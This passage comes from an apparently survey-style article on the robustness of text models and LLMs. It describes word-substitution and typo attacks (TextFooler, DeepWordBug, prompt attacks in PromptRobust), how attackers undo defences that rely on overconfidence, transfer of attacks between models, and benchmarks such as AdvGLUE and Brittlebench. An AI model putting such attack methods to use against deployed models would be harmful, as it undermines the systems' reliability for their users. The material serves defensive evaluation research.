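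Jia and colleagues reduce this problem by training the model both to answer correctly and to keep the limits close together. On IMDB reviews, they could guarantee correct answers from their best model, a convolutional network, for 74.2% of reviews. The genetic attack left its accuracy at 75.0%, so its true worst-case accuracy lies between these figures. Under the same attack, an ordinary model of the same kind scored 7.9%, and one trained on random substitutions scored 35.2%. A typical review had about 10³¹ permitted versions, yet calculating the limits for 1,000 reviews took five seconds, while the genetic attack took over three hours. The training again lowered accuracy on unaltered reviews, from 89% to 81%.

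The guarantee covers only swaps on the list, which in this case contains at most eight neighbours per word. If an attacker changes "best" to "greatest" in the example, the model's numbers for "greatest" may lie outside the limits. The guarantee also doesn't cover misspellings, extra words or reordered sentences. The list may also contain words that change the meaning, because Jia and colleagues took their candidates from the same kind of embedding in which Chiang and Lee found few true synonyms. A certified model has to give the same answer after these swaps too, even if the right answer has changed.

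Similar calculations can cover changes to characters. Jones and colleagues cite earlier work in which Huang and colleagues guaranteed 74.9% accuracy on film-review sentences with up to three letters replaced, though the guarantee did not cover inserted or deleted letters. According to Jones and colleagues, such methods did not work for BERT at the time because a typo can change the number of tokens in a word, which leaves no fixed row of numbers to put limits on, and because the limits become less precise with each additional layer.

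### Robustness that disappears when confidence is rescaled

When a defence has no guarantee, developers usually judge it by whether attacks fail. Raina and colleagues found that attacks can fail only because a model's confidence scores are extreme, even when the model is no better at handling altered text.

A classifier computes a raw score $l_c$ for each label $c$ and converts the scores into confidences. Dividing the scores by a number $T$, called the temperature, makes the confidences more or less extreme:

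$$P(c) = \frac{e^{l_c/T}}{\sum_i e^{l_i/T}}$$

Suppose there are two labels and the right one's raw score is 3 points higher. With $T = 1$, the model's confidence is 95%. If a misspelling cuts the difference to 2 points, the confidence falls to 88%, so the attacker knows that the edit helped. With $T = 0.1$, both confidences are above 99.9999%, and the computer may round both to 100%, so the attacker can no longer tell whether the edit helped. Dividing by $T$ never changes the predicted label, because it keeps the scores in the same order.

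When Raina and colleagues made DeBERTa overconfident in this way, its accuracy on film-review sentences under TextFooler rose from 17.8% to 54.4%. They then showed how an attacker could undo the gain. They used ordinary labelled texts to find a temperature that gave realistic confidences, and searched for attacks using the rescaled scores. On the resulting texts, the accuracy of the overconfident model, without rescaling, was 17.8% again. An attacker needs the model's raw scores to do this rescaling.

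Developers can also create this illusion by accident. One adversarial training method that Raina and colleagues adapted from image classification seemed to raise accuracy under TextFooler to 56.5%, but the figure fell to 18.4% after rescaling. They traced the overconfidence to a step that standardises the size of the gradients during training. Adding the same step to ordinary training raised the apparent accuracy to 47.2%, which fell to 18.8% after rescaling.

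Training at a high temperature gave a smaller but real improvement. It pushes the model's raw scores further apart, which makes the label harder to change. With $T = 200$, accuracy after rescaling rose from 18.8% to 26.8% under TextFooler and from 21.1% to 35.2% under DeepWordBug, while accuracy on unaltered text fell by one point. The training used no attacks, so the gain doesn't depend on having seen a particular kind of edit, but the model still misclassified most of the attacked texts.

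### Rewriting the text

Gupta, Blum and colleagues (2023), in *Don't Retrain, Just Rewrite*, also tried to protect models without retraining them. They trained a language model called ATINTER to turn attacked texts back into the originals. The training data consisted of TextFooler's attacks on a BERT film-review classifier, both half-finished and final, and unaltered texts, which ATINTER had to learn to leave unchanged.

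Gupta and colleagues then placed the same rewriter in front of three other classifiers:

| Classifier | Clean accuracy | TextFooler's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| BERT (used to train ATINTER) | 92.4% → 92.0% | 95.2% → 76.0% |
| RoBERTa | 94.1% → 93.7% | 95.0% → 74.9% |
| DistilBERT | 90.0% → 89.5% | 97.1% → 82.2% |
| ALBERT | 91.1% → 90.4% | 95.8% → 81.0% |

When ATINTER rewrote the texts, TextFooler's success rate against the three new classifiers fell by an average of 16.6 percentage points, nearly as much as against BERT. ATINTER therefore doesn't depend on one classifier's particular weaknesses. But TextFooler still succeeded on about three-quarters or more of the texts, and it was the same attack that ATINTER was trained to undo.

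The benefit was smaller against other attacks on BERT. DeepWordBug's success rate fell by 6.7 percentage points and BAE's by only 0.3. Gupta and colleagues suggest that BAE differs more from TextFooler because it takes its substitutions from a masked language model. The film-review rewriter's benefit also varied by task. It lowered TextFooler's success rate by 12.6 points on AG-News but by only 1.7 on MNLI. A rewriter trained on AG-News lowered the AG-News rate by 54.8 points, from 81.8% to 27.0%.

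Larger rewriters did better. Averaged over five attacks on BERT, the attack success rate fell from 78.1% with a 60-million-parameter rewriter to 54.1% with a 3-billion-parameter one. All of these models are small by current standards, so the results don't show how well a large language model would do. The standard version of ATINTER, with 220 million parameters, was slower than a defence that retrained the classifier, taking 95 milliseconds per text instead of 22.

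### Using an attack on a different model

An attacker who can't query a model may search for attacks on another model and try them on the target. Abad Rocamora and colleagues took successful attacks on one of three models (BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT) and tried them on the others. The highest transfer rate was 55.48%, from BERT to RoBERTa with Charmer on MNLI. On AG-News, the rate never exceeded 9.77% for any combination of models, with either Charmer or TextFooler. When Charmer attacked BERT directly on AG-News, it succeeded on 98.5% of texts.

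One likely reason is that an attack stops as soon as the label changes, so the altered text barely fools the first model, and a model that weighs the words slightly differently may still get it right. Even different versions of the same model can resist transferred attacks. Raina and colleagues tried attacks found on an ordinary DeBERTa model against the overconfident one. Accuracy fell, but not as far as when they rescaled the overconfident model's confidences and searched for new attacks.

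The higher rate on MNLI may come partly from edits such as "Got able" for "not able", which can change the meaning of the text enough to justify a different answer from several models.

Low transfer rates make it harder to attack a model that the attacker can't query, but they also make stored attacks a poor test of a new model. A model that resists examples that fooled BERT may still fail against a search aimed at the model itself. The 2-point loss that Alavi and colleagues found with stored attack typos may therefore be far smaller than the loss a new search would cause.

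## Do gains against attacks carry over to new kinds of text?

Text from a new source can differ from a model's training data even when every word is spelled correctly. In *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models* (2023), Li, Liu and colleagues divide such differences into changes of genre, such as from news to fiction, and changes of sub-population, such as from reviews of American restaurants to reviews of Chinese ones. Models often do worse on such text, and there is little evidence that defending them against attacks helps. Training on more varied data helps more often. Much of this argument began with research on image classifiers, where researchers could compare hundreds of models.

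### Robustness apart from accuracy

In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 204 models built for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They call a shift synthetic if someone modified existing images to test robustness, for example by blurring or attacking them, and natural if the images are unmodified. One of their natural tests, ImageNetV2, is a new set of photographs that other researchers collected to reproduce the original test set.

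A model that is more accurate on the original test usually does better on new images too, so a higher score on new images needn't mean that it is more robust. Taori and colleagues therefore used 78 ordinary models to estimate a baseline $\beta$, which predicts a model's accuracy under the shift from its accuracy on the original test. Effective robustness is how far a model $f$ exceeds that prediction:

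$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_2(f) - \beta\big(\text{acc}_1(f)\big)$$

Here $\text{acc}_1$ is accuracy on the original test and $\text{acc}_2$ is accuracy under the shift. Suppose that ordinary models with 80% accuracy typically score 70% on the new images, and those with 90% score 80%. A model that falls from 80% to 75% has an effective robustness of +5 points. A model that falls from 90% to 76% has an effective robustness of −4 points, although it gets more of the new images right than the first model.

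A defence can raise effective robustness and still make a model worse on both tests, so Taori and colleagues also report relative robustness, the change the defence causes in $\text{acc}_2$. On one set of video frames, adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of +6.7 points but a relative robustness of −8.5. They did better than their low ordinary accuracy predicted, but worse than similar models without adversarial training.

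Effective robustness on ImageNetV2 had a correlation of 0.24 with robustness to corruptions such as blur and noise, and −0.05 with robustness to attacks. Robustness to corruptions therefore accounts for about 6% of the variation in effective robustness. The correlations may be low partly because few models had much effective robustness on ImageNetV2, which leaves little variation to predict. However, Taori and colleagues reached similar conclusions on their other natural tests.

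These are correlations across models, and they don't show what happens when a developer changes a model. Robustness to some corruptions, such as changes in brightness, predicted robustness to new datasets better than robustness to other corruptions did. But models trained on images with altered brightness had little effective robustness on those datasets. Conversely, a weak average correlation doesn't rule out a benefit for a particular kind of shift. One adversarially trained model did well on ImageNet-R, a collection of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of objects, with an effective robustness of 22.7 points and a relative robustness of 5.7.

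Training on far more data was the only method that helped on several natural shifts, but it did not help reliably. Among the accurate models, the largest effective robustness on the new datasets was about 2 points, and one model trained on 300 million images was slightly below zero.

### Why resisting attacks can increase reliance on the wrong cues

*Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, treats resistance to altered inputs and performance on unfamiliar text as separate abilities that may conflict. In *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022) describe one way such a conflict can arise in image classifiers, involving spurious features. These features tend to appear with the right label in the training data but don't determine it, like the grass behind a cow in a photograph.

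Their argument uses a model that multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose there are two features, the animal's shape and its background, and they always have the same value in training. The model can put a weight of 1 on the shape and 0 on the background, or 0.5 on each, and its predictions will be the same. Now suppose an attacker can change the features by $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$, with a shared budget $\delta_1^2 + \delta_2^2 \le \epsilon^2$. The most the attacker can change the prediction is

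$$\epsilon\sqrt{\theta_1^2 + \theta_2^2}$$

where $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are the weights. This is $\epsilon$ if the model uses only the shape, but about $0.71\epsilon$ if it uses both features. Adversarial training therefore favours using the background, because the attacker has to spread the budget over two features. When the model later meets a cow on a beach, half of its prediction comes from a misleading cue.

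The result depends on the attacker's limits. If the attacker can change each feature separately by up to $\epsilon$, the model's output can change by at most $\epsilon(|\theta_1| + |\theta_2|)$. This equals $\epsilon$ in both cases, so using the background gives no advantage. Moayeri and colleagues show that using the background helps again if the spurious feature has larger values than the real one, because a change of $\epsilon$ is then smaller relative to the spurious feature.

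Moayeri and colleagues found the predicted pattern in 20 adversarially trained image models. The models lost more accuracy on ObjectNet, which shows household objects against unusual backgrounds and from unusual angles, than their lower accuracy on ordinary images would explain. There was no such extra loss on images with added noise or blur, which keep objects on their usual backgrounds. They also tested the models on objects placed on backgrounds from other classes. Nine of the ten models trained against attacks with a limit on the total change across all pixels lost more accuracy than ordinary models, compared with five of the ten trained against attacks with a separate limit on each pixel.

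A text attack that may change only a few words must also split those changes among the words a classifier relies on. If a director's films mostly got bad reviews in the training data, a sentiment classifier might become harder to attack by relying on the director's name as well as on words such as "dull". It would then do worse on reviews of the director's better films. This extends the argument beyond what Moayeri and colleagues tested, but it is a reason to test defended text models on text from new sources.

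### Text from new sources

The image results are suggestive but not conclusive evidence about text. Resistance to text edits might be more useful in practice, because people do make typos and reword sentences, whereas cameras don't produce the pixel patterns of an attack. Language models also learn from large and varied collections of text before being adapted to a task, while most of the image models that Taori and colleagues tested had learned only from ImageNet.

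Text models score much lower on text from new sources. *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models* (Miller, Krauth and colleagues, 2020) tested many models on new questions in the style of SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. The average F1 score fell by 3.8 points on New York Times articles, 14.0 on Reddit posts and 17.4 on Amazon reviews. People's scores fell little or not at all, so the new questions were not simply harder.

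Accuracy on familiar data also predicts performance on new text, but less uniformly than for images. *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models* (2022) compared over 350 models on 16 datasets. Within certain groups, such as models that learn a task from examples in the prompt, scores on familiar data accurately predicted scores on new data. The baseline $\beta$ for a text model may therefore need to account for how developers adapted the model to the task.

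### Changing the training data

Gokhale, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Generalized but not Robust?*, changed how they trained a model and measured the effects on both unfamiliar and perturbed text. This is better evidence of cause and effect than a correlation across models. They compared ordinary training on one dataset with four alternatives: adding other datasets for the same task, adding copies of the training examples with small word edits, discounting known shortcuts, and filtering out 90% of the data.

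Filtering removes examples that simple classifiers find easy. These examples may be easy because of a superficial cue. For example, Li and colleagues note that people who write contradictions for natural language inference often just negate the first sentence, so models learn to associate "no" and "never" with contradiction.

The table gives accuracy for language inference and the share of exactly correct answers for question answering. "Perturbed" is the average over six fixed kinds of edit, including typos and synonym swaps.

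| Training | Inference: ordinary test | Inference: unfamiliar | Inference: perturbed | Questions: ordinary test | Questions: unfamiliar | Questions: perturbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One dataset | 89.6 | 61.7 | 79.7 | 63.8 | 32.9 | 59.5 |
| More datasets | 87.8 | 63.3 | 80.0 | 65.1 | 42.7 | 61.0 |
| Added word edits | 87.2 | 63.1 | 80.0 | 63.8 | 32.4 | 60.5 |
| Discounted shortcuts | 81.8 | 63.4 | 80.1 | 64.6 | 34.3 | 60.6 |
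| Filtered data | 62.6 | 65.8 | 64.3 | 49.6 | 21.4 | 47.4 |

On language inference, filtering gave the highest score on unfamiliar text and by far the lowest on perturbed text. Two details in the results weaken this evidence for a trade-off between the two kinds of robustness.

The filtered model's accuracy on the ordinary test had already fallen to 62.6%, slightly below its 64.3% on perturbed text. Its accuracy on perturbed text was low because it did badly on this kind of text in general, not because it was more sensitive to the edits. An attack run on each model supports this explanation, since it needed nearly as many queries on average to fool the filtered model (51) as the ordinary one (54).

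The gain on unfamiliar text also came entirely from HANS, a set of artificial sentence pairs designed to catch models that rely on shared words. For example, "The judge was thanked by the lawyer" doesn't entail "The judge thanked the lawyer". The 65.8% is an average of ten scores, three of them from HANS. Those three rose by 6 to 18 points, while the average of the other seven hardly changed. None of the inference tests was an ordinary sample from a new source. The question-answering tests did use new sources, including biomedical articles and textbooks, and filtering lowered the score on them by more than 11 points.

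Of these methods, adding small word edits to the training data is the most similar to the defences against attacks. For question answering, it raised the score on perturbed text by about 1 point and lowered the score on new sources by 0.6. For inference, both scores rose slightly. Training on more datasets raised the question-answering score by nearly 10 points on new sources but by only 1.4 on perturbed questions, about as much as on ordinary ones. Gains on new sources and gains on perturbed text can therefore be largely independent, even when both scores rise.

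Gokhale and colleagues found a positive correlation between the two kinds of robustness in classifiers of handwritten digits, but it arose because more training data improved both. Improving one by other means might not improve the other.

### Accurate models that still fail simple tests

Gupta and colleagues re-scored attacks on 19 models and also examined how well those models handled text from new sources and tests of specific skills. They took 101 pairs of training and test sets from recent research papers. For 14 pairs with a test set from a new source, at least one model had over 90% accuracy on familiar data and lost no more than 3 percentage points on the new data. Nearly all the pairs for judging whether two sentences mean the same thing, or whether evidence supports a claim, remained difficult.

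Sentiment classifiers did well on these tests, even though many of the most successful word-substitution attacks were on film reviews. Question answering showed the opposite pattern. For each test, the table gives the best F1 score among models that scored at least 85 on familiar questions, and how far it fell below the same model's score on those questions.

| Test | Best F1 | Loss |
|---|---|---|
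| Ordinary paraphrases | 92.6 | 1.4 |
| Misleading paraphrases | 85.9 | 8.1 |
| Questions about news articles (NewsQA) | 66.6 | 24.9 |
| Real search queries (Natural Questions) | 66.5 | 26.4 |

These models handled reworded questions much better than the BERT model that Gan and Ng tested, which lost 26 points on misleading paraphrases, but they still lost about 25 points on new sources. Some of that loss may come from different conventions about answer length, which a model can't know without examples. Even so, a developer who tested only paraphrases would not have known to expect the loss.

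Gupta and colleagues also used CheckList, a method that tests a model on one skill at a time. Suppose a model judges whether two questions are duplicates. CheckList uses three types of test:

- A minimum functionality test is a simple case the model should get right. "How do I get from Rome to Paris?" and "How do I get from Paris to Rome?" are not duplicates.
- An invariance test makes a change that shouldn't affect the answer, such as a typo in one question.
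- A directional test makes a change that should affect it. If two questions about Rome are duplicates, replacing "Rome" with "Madrid" in only one of them should make the model answer "not duplicates".

All 19 models had over 89% accuracy on the ordinary test for this task, but one scored only 51% on CheckList. Every model scored below 95% on more than half of the 53 separate tests. Larger models generally did better, but the improvement levelled off, and some scores fell by 10 points from one model size to the next larger one.

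Contrast sets are groups of nearly identical texts with different right answers. For example, one version of a review might say "I would happily watch it again" and another "I would never watch it again". Gupta and colleagues prompted the 11-billion-parameter Flan-T5 model with contrast sets for ten tasks. Its consistency, the share of sets in which it got every text right, was much lower than its accuracy on the original texts, and asking it to reason step by step hardly helped.

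Part of that difference is arithmetic, since a model that gets each text right 90% of the time, independently, will get all four texts in a group right only 66% of the time. Still, contrast sets can detect the kind of insensitive model that Jia and Liang described, which typo and synonym attacks miss.

### Training on questions people wrote to fool a model

People can write a wider range of difficult examples than a word-swapping program can. In adversarial data collection, workers write questions while a model tries to answer them, and developers then train on those questions. If training on attacks can help models handle new kinds of text, this method seems promising.

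In *Beat the AI*, Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues (2020) had workers write questions about Wikipedia passages until a model's answer differed enough from their own. The researchers did this separately with BiDAF, BERT and RoBERTa, ordered from weakest to strongest. The table shows F1 scores for RoBERTa after training on 10,000 questions of each kind.

| Training questions | SQuAD | Natural Questions | DROP |
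|---|---|---|---|
| From SQuAD | 82.8 | 62.8 | 39.4 |
| Written to beat BiDAF | 80.0 | 66.9 | 55.4 |
| Written to beat BERT | 75.1 | 63.6 | 52.6 |
| Written to beat RoBERTa | 72.1 | 61.6 | 51.2 |

The large gains were on DROP, whose writers had also tried to beat BiDAF. On SQuAD and Natural Questions, whose questions people wrote without trying to fool a model, the scores fell as the model in the loop became stronger. Bartolo and colleagues suggest that beating a stronger model takes less typical questions. The loss on SQuAD disappeared when they combined the new questions with the full SQuAD training set.

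Some of these questions revealed quirks of a single training run rather than lasting weaknesses. When Bartolo and colleagues retrained BERT on the same data with a different random starting point, its answers were exactly right on about 19% of the questions that the original model had failed.

Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, made a fairer comparison by randomly assigning workers to write questions that would fool BERT, to write questions that would fool another model, or to write questions with no model present. All groups received the same passages and base pay, and workers facing a model earned a bonus for each question that fooled it. The table shows F1 scores for RoBERTa after training on equal numbers of questions. "All attempts" is a random sample of the questions written to fool BERT, whether or not they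 succeeded.

| Test | No model present | All attempts | Successful attempts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bartolo and colleagues' questions written to beat RoBERTa | 23.4 | 31.6 | 32.2 |
| DROP | 38.9 | 51.2 | 46.8 |
| Natural Questions | 61.7 | 62.6 | 56.6 |
| NewsQA | 61.9 | 56.1 | 50.7 |
| TriviaQA | 58.3 | 52.5 | 45.9 |
| Average of 12 datasets from other sources | 57.5 | 55.6 | 51.0 |

Training on adversarial questions improved models' performance on other adversarial questions but usually hurt it on other datasets. The two studies agree more than their conclusions suggest, since both found large gains on DROP and little change on Natural Questions when the question writers had tried to fool BERT. Bartolo and colleagues tested fewer outside datasets, so they were less likely to find losses.

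The workers' choice of questions helps explain the pattern. Workers trying to fool BERT asked fewer questions about dates and people, probably because BERT answered these well, and more that needed arithmetic. DROP contains many arithmetic questions, so training on the workers' questions improved results on it. Each adversarial dataset contained more of the kinds of question that one model answered poorly, and training on it helped most on tests that also contained more questions of those kinds.

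Keeping only the successful attempts made the results worse on all 12 datasets, possibly because a question with a wrongly marked answer also counts as fooling the model, so this selection favors mislabeled questions. Mixing the questions with 23,100 existing ones reduced the average disadvantage of using all attempts from 1.9 points to 1.1.

These studies collected adversarial questions only once against each model. *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (Wallace, Williams and colleagues, 2021) repeated the process for 20 rounds on language inference, retraining the model after every round. It used only ten passages to keep this feasible. It tested the resulting models on about 1,000 examples that researchers had written about the same passages without trying to fool a model.

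Training on ordinary data gave the best accuracy for the first four rounds. By round 20, the model trained on adversarial data made 26% fewer errors than the one trained on ordinary data. Its accuracy was 84.4%, compared with 93.2% for people. The adversarial examples were also more varied in wording and structure. When Wallace and colleagues trained a different model, ALBERT, on the same data, its accuracy was 85.8% with adversarial data and 83.1% with ordinary data, so adversarial data led to 16% fewer errors.

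The benefit carried over to new writers and another model, but not to new passages. On HANS and on a set of sentence pairs from other genres, all the models did about equally well, including the one without the extra training. Ten passages may be too few to teach a model anything that applies to other texts, so the experiment leaves open whether 20 rounds on thousands of passages would help.

### Both kinds of robustness in larger models

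In *On Adversarial Robustness and Out-of-Distribution Robustness of Large Language Models*, Yang, Tab and colleagues (2024) tested whether methods designed to improve robustness to either attacks or unfamiliar text improved both. The gains carried over only to a limited extent. The correlation between the two kinds of robustness was about zero for the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, negative for the 13-billion-parameter version and positive for Mixtral. Because the correlation differed so much between models, a good result on attacks is no basis for predicting how a new model will do on unfamiliar text.

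Training a model on another dataset first doesn't reliably protect it against attacks either. *On Adversarial Robustness of Language Models in Transfer Learning* (2025) compared models trained this way with models trained directly on the target dataset. In one case, the earlier training raised the success rate of the A2T attack from 25.4% to 33.0% but lowered that of another attack, TextFooler, from 66.7% to 64.1%. In another case, it lowered A2T's rate to 19.0% and left TextFooler's almost unchanged. Testing with only one of these attacks could therefore have led to the wrong conclusion about the other.

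For current chatbots, it is also hard to know which text is new. *On the Robustness of ChatGPT* (2023) points out that ChatGPT's training data may include all of GLUE, a standard set of language tasks, so older GLUE-based tests of unfamiliar text don't work for it. A good score could reflect robustness or memory. Text written after a model's training ended avoids this problem, but only until developers train the next model on it.

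## What do perturbation benchmarks show about current language models?

Perturbation benchmarks use many of the same edits as attacks, but most don't search for the edits that harm a particular model. Their scores therefore depend on which edits the designers chose and how many errors they added to each text. In tests published in 2025 and 2026, models still lost accuracy on altered questions, but the largest losses came from edits that few users would make.

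### From searched edits to fixed ones

*TextFlint* (Gui, Wang and colleagues, 2021) is a toolkit that combines 80 rule-based edits, which never query the model, with 16 attacks, which need the model's confidence scores. Twenty of the edits work for almost any task, such as random typos, keyboard errors and misreadings in scanned text ("l1ke" for "like"). The other 60 are for particular tasks, and some are meant to change the meaning. One turns "There is an apple on the desk" into "There is an imponderable on the desk". This would ruin a translation test, but it is a fair test for a program that labels nouns and verbs, because the new word is still a noun here.

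Wang and colleagues also searched for edits that fool models, but ran the search only once, in advance. They attacked BERT, RoBERTa and a combination of several RoBERTa models, and put the altered texts that fooled all three into a fixed test, AdvGLUE. The test therefore measures later models on edits chosen to fool these older ones. It also includes human-written examples and fixed distractions, such as random web addresses.

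Roughly 90% of the attacks' output didn't make it into AdvGLUE, and automatic filters removed most of it. They cut 60 to 80% of the examples, because the examples didn't fool other models or changed too many words. Human readers then rejected roughly 50 to 70% of the rest.

DeBERTa, the best model that Wang and colleagues tested, averaged 92.7 on the ordinary tasks and 60.9 on AdvGLUE. It scored 74.9 on the texts with typos but 22.8 on a set of inference problems that people had written to fool models. The AdvGLUE average therefore reflects both resistance to small edits and the ability to solve harder problems.

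*PromptRobust*, first released in 2023 as PromptBench, applies the search to the instruction that a language model often receives before a text, such as "Decide whether this review is positive or negative". The attack looks for the one altered instruction that lowers performance the most across a whole set of texts, which takes about 100 passes through the data on average. The benchmark reports relative losses, so a fall from 80% to 60% is a loss of 25%.

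Averaged over models and tasks, word swaps from BERT-Attack lowered performance by 33%, typos from TextBugger by 21%, and typos from DeepWordBug by 17%. When the prompt also contained three solved examples, the average loss over all attacks fell from about 33% to 21%.

The average loss was 69% for Vicuna-13B, 51% for the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, 18% for ChatGPT and 8% for GPT-4. GPT-4's figure isn't comparable with the others, because searching for attacks on GPT-4 was too expensive and the researchers instead gave it altered instructions they had found by attacking ChatGPT. Attacks often transfer poorly between models. When the researchers tried ChatGPT's altered instructions on two open models, Flan-T5-large and UL2, no attack caused an average loss above 8%. GPT-4's low figure may therefore reflect poor transfer more than robustness.

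The stated aim of *PromptRobust* was to imitate mistakes users might make. Its search is a poor way to do this because it picks the most damaging instruction it can find.

### The edits in Brittlebench

Brittlebench, which researchers at Meta and two universities released in March 2026 and revised in October, has no search. Romanou and colleagues applied 15 kinds of edit to six multiple-choice tests, which cover general knowledge, science, mathematics, logic and common misconceptions. The edits fall into four groups:

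- Word-level edits add typos, drop common words, put spaces around punctuation, insert runs of spaces, merge words or split them.
- Padding puts five quotation marks, spaces or line breaks at each end of the prompt.
- Added context gives the model a persona, an emotional phrase or an explanatory paraphrase.
- Paraphrases, written by GPT-4o, change the words, the sentence structure or both.

Romanou and colleagues accept an edit if the right answer stays the same and the question still contains the information needed to find it. They had GPT-5 check 2,400 pairs of original and altered questions, made with the four edits most likely to cause problems, and all but five pairs (99.8%) passed. One kind of failure came from splitting phrases such as "greater than", which can change the logic of a question.

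The true failure rate may be higher. Three experts checked a smaller sample, and GPT-5 agreed with them on 94% of the pairs. If GPT-5 found almost no failures in that sample either, the experts must have found failures in about 6% of the pairs. The experts and GPT-5 also saw the original beside the altered version, which makes a badly misspelled question easier to read. A stronger check would have people answer the altered questions without seeing the originals.

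### Item difficulty and prompt sensitivity

Romanou and colleagues also measured how often edits change whether an answer is right. This invented table shows a model's results on four questions, each in four versions, with a 1 for each right answer and a 0 for each wrong one.

| Question | Original | Typos | Quotation marks | Paraphrase | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
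| B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.00 |

Question A is easy for this model and D is too hard, whatever the wording. The results for B and C depend on the version. Let $p_i$ be the share of versions of question $i$ that the model gets right, $\bar{p}$ the average of these shares, and $n$ the number of questions. The variance of all the 1s and 0s then splits into two parts:

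$$\bar{p}(1-\bar{p}) = \underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (p_i-\bar{p})^2}_{\text{item difficulty}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)}_{\text{prompt sensitivity}}$$

Half of the 16 answers are right, so the total variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Item difficulty accounts for

$$\frac{0.5^2 + 0.25^2 + 0.25^2 + 0.5^2}{4} \approx 0.156$$

and prompt sensitivity for

$$\frac{0 + 0.75 \times 0.25 + 0.25 \times 0.75 + 0}{4} \approx 0.094$$

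The brittleness score is the second part divided by the total, or about 38% in this example. Romanou and colleagues report scores of roughly 50% for most of the open models they tested, and more than 25% for Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.

This method detects changes that don't show up in average accuracy. *perturber* describes an edit that swaps easily confused words. This changed about 50 answers for each of several models, but their average accuracy stayed almost the same because the edit corrected about as many answers as it made wrong.

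However, a model can have a high brittleness score and lose little accuracy. If a model gets each question right in nine out of ten versions, all the questions are equally difficult for it, so its brittleness score is 100% even though its accuracy is 90%. A model that gets the same half of the questions right in every version has a score of 0% and an accuracy of 50%.

Guessing can also raise measured prompt sensitivity. If a model doesn't know the answer, a small edit may change which option it picks, and the occasional lucky guess then counts as prompt sensitivity. This may help explain why prompt sensitivity accounted for more than half of the variance on GPQA, a test of very difficult science questions. Romanou and colleagues suggest instead that many models are now similarly able on GPQA and MMLU, a broad knowledge test, which leaves robustness as the main difference between them.

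They also ran each model only once per version, so random variation between runs counts as prompt sensitivity, and they describe their estimate as an upper bound. The score also depends on the choice of edits, since harsher edits would raise it for every model.

### The losses in Brittlebench

The table shows accuracy on the original questions and the drop in accuracy, in percentage points, from the most damaging edit in each group. All figures are averages over the six tests, which were run with no solved examples in the prompt.

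| Model | Original accuracy | Word-level | Padding | Added context | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6% | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 74.0% | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 81.5% | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 78.5% | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 66.4% | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 43.5% | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

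The October version's main finding is that average performance falls by up to about 21%, while *perturber* quotes an earlier figure of 12%. The 21% figure seems to come from Llama 3.1-8B, whose accuracy fell from 43.5% to 21.9% when the prompt was put in quotation marks. That is a loss of 21.6 percentage points, or about half of the model's correct answers.

Much of this loss may come from errors in answer format rather than from misunderstanding the question. The scoring program accepts an answer only if it is inside a particular tag, so a correct answer outside the tag is marked wrong. When the prompt also contained solved examples, the same quotation marks reduced the model's accuracy from 33.1% to 10.7%. Guessing among four options would give about 25%, so many replies probably contained no usable answer.

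The losses for Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 are each the worst result in their group. Claude Opus 4.5's 6.5-point loss came from inserting runs of up to ten spaces, while typos lowered its score by 4.3 points. Averaged over all six word-level edits, the loss was about 3.2 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 5.5 for GPT-5. The losses also varied a lot between tests. The 95% confidence intervals for the worst word-level edit overlap, at 4.2 to 10.1 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.1 to 17.2 for GPT-5, so these results don't show that GPT-5 is more sensitive.

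Ten of the 15 edits lowered GPT-5's score by 3.5 to 5.7 points, including all the paraphrases and all the added context. Adding spaces around punctuation was also among the ten, though it lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by only 0.2 points. Such different edits seem unlikely to each confuse GPT-5 to nearly the same degree. A shared cause, such as more replies in the wrong format, is plausible, but one run per version isn't enough to test this. The 5.7-point loss is therefore weak evidence that GPT-5 has particular trouble with paraphrases.

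The small losses on paraphrases for the other models may understate how much rewording can hurt them. Romanou and colleagues point out that GPT-4o may have made the questions easier by paraphrasing them in more standard language. Llama 3.1-8B scored 1.8 to 3.2 points higher on the paraphrases than on the originals. Rewording can also make questions harder for a model, as when Gan and Ng reused words that appeared near a wrong answer.

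### When the test format changes the result

Romanou and colleagues also tested two tasks in which the model writes its own answer. On HumanEval, where it completes short programs, word-level edits reduced Qwen3-32B's score from 37.2% to 0.9% and Llama 3.3-70B's from 47.6% to 1.8%. The models often copied the errors into their code. For example, split words in the prompt led to the line "return numbe r - i nt(numbe r)", which has the right logic but doesn't run. This would be a serious problem for a programming assistant, but it is weak evidence of whether the models understood the task.

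On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, word-level edits reduced Qwen3-32B's score from 65.1% to 50.2%, and padding reduced it to 20.5%. Added context raised Llama 3.3-70B's score from 53.8% to 65.6%. But *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations* (Zhuo, Ning and colleagues, 2025) reports a score of 95.6% for Qwen3-32B on unmodified GSM8K problems. The 30-point difference between the two scores on unmodified problems is larger than most of the losses from edits, which suggests that the prompt format and the method of extracting answers affect scores at least as much as the edits do.

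### Changes in model rankings

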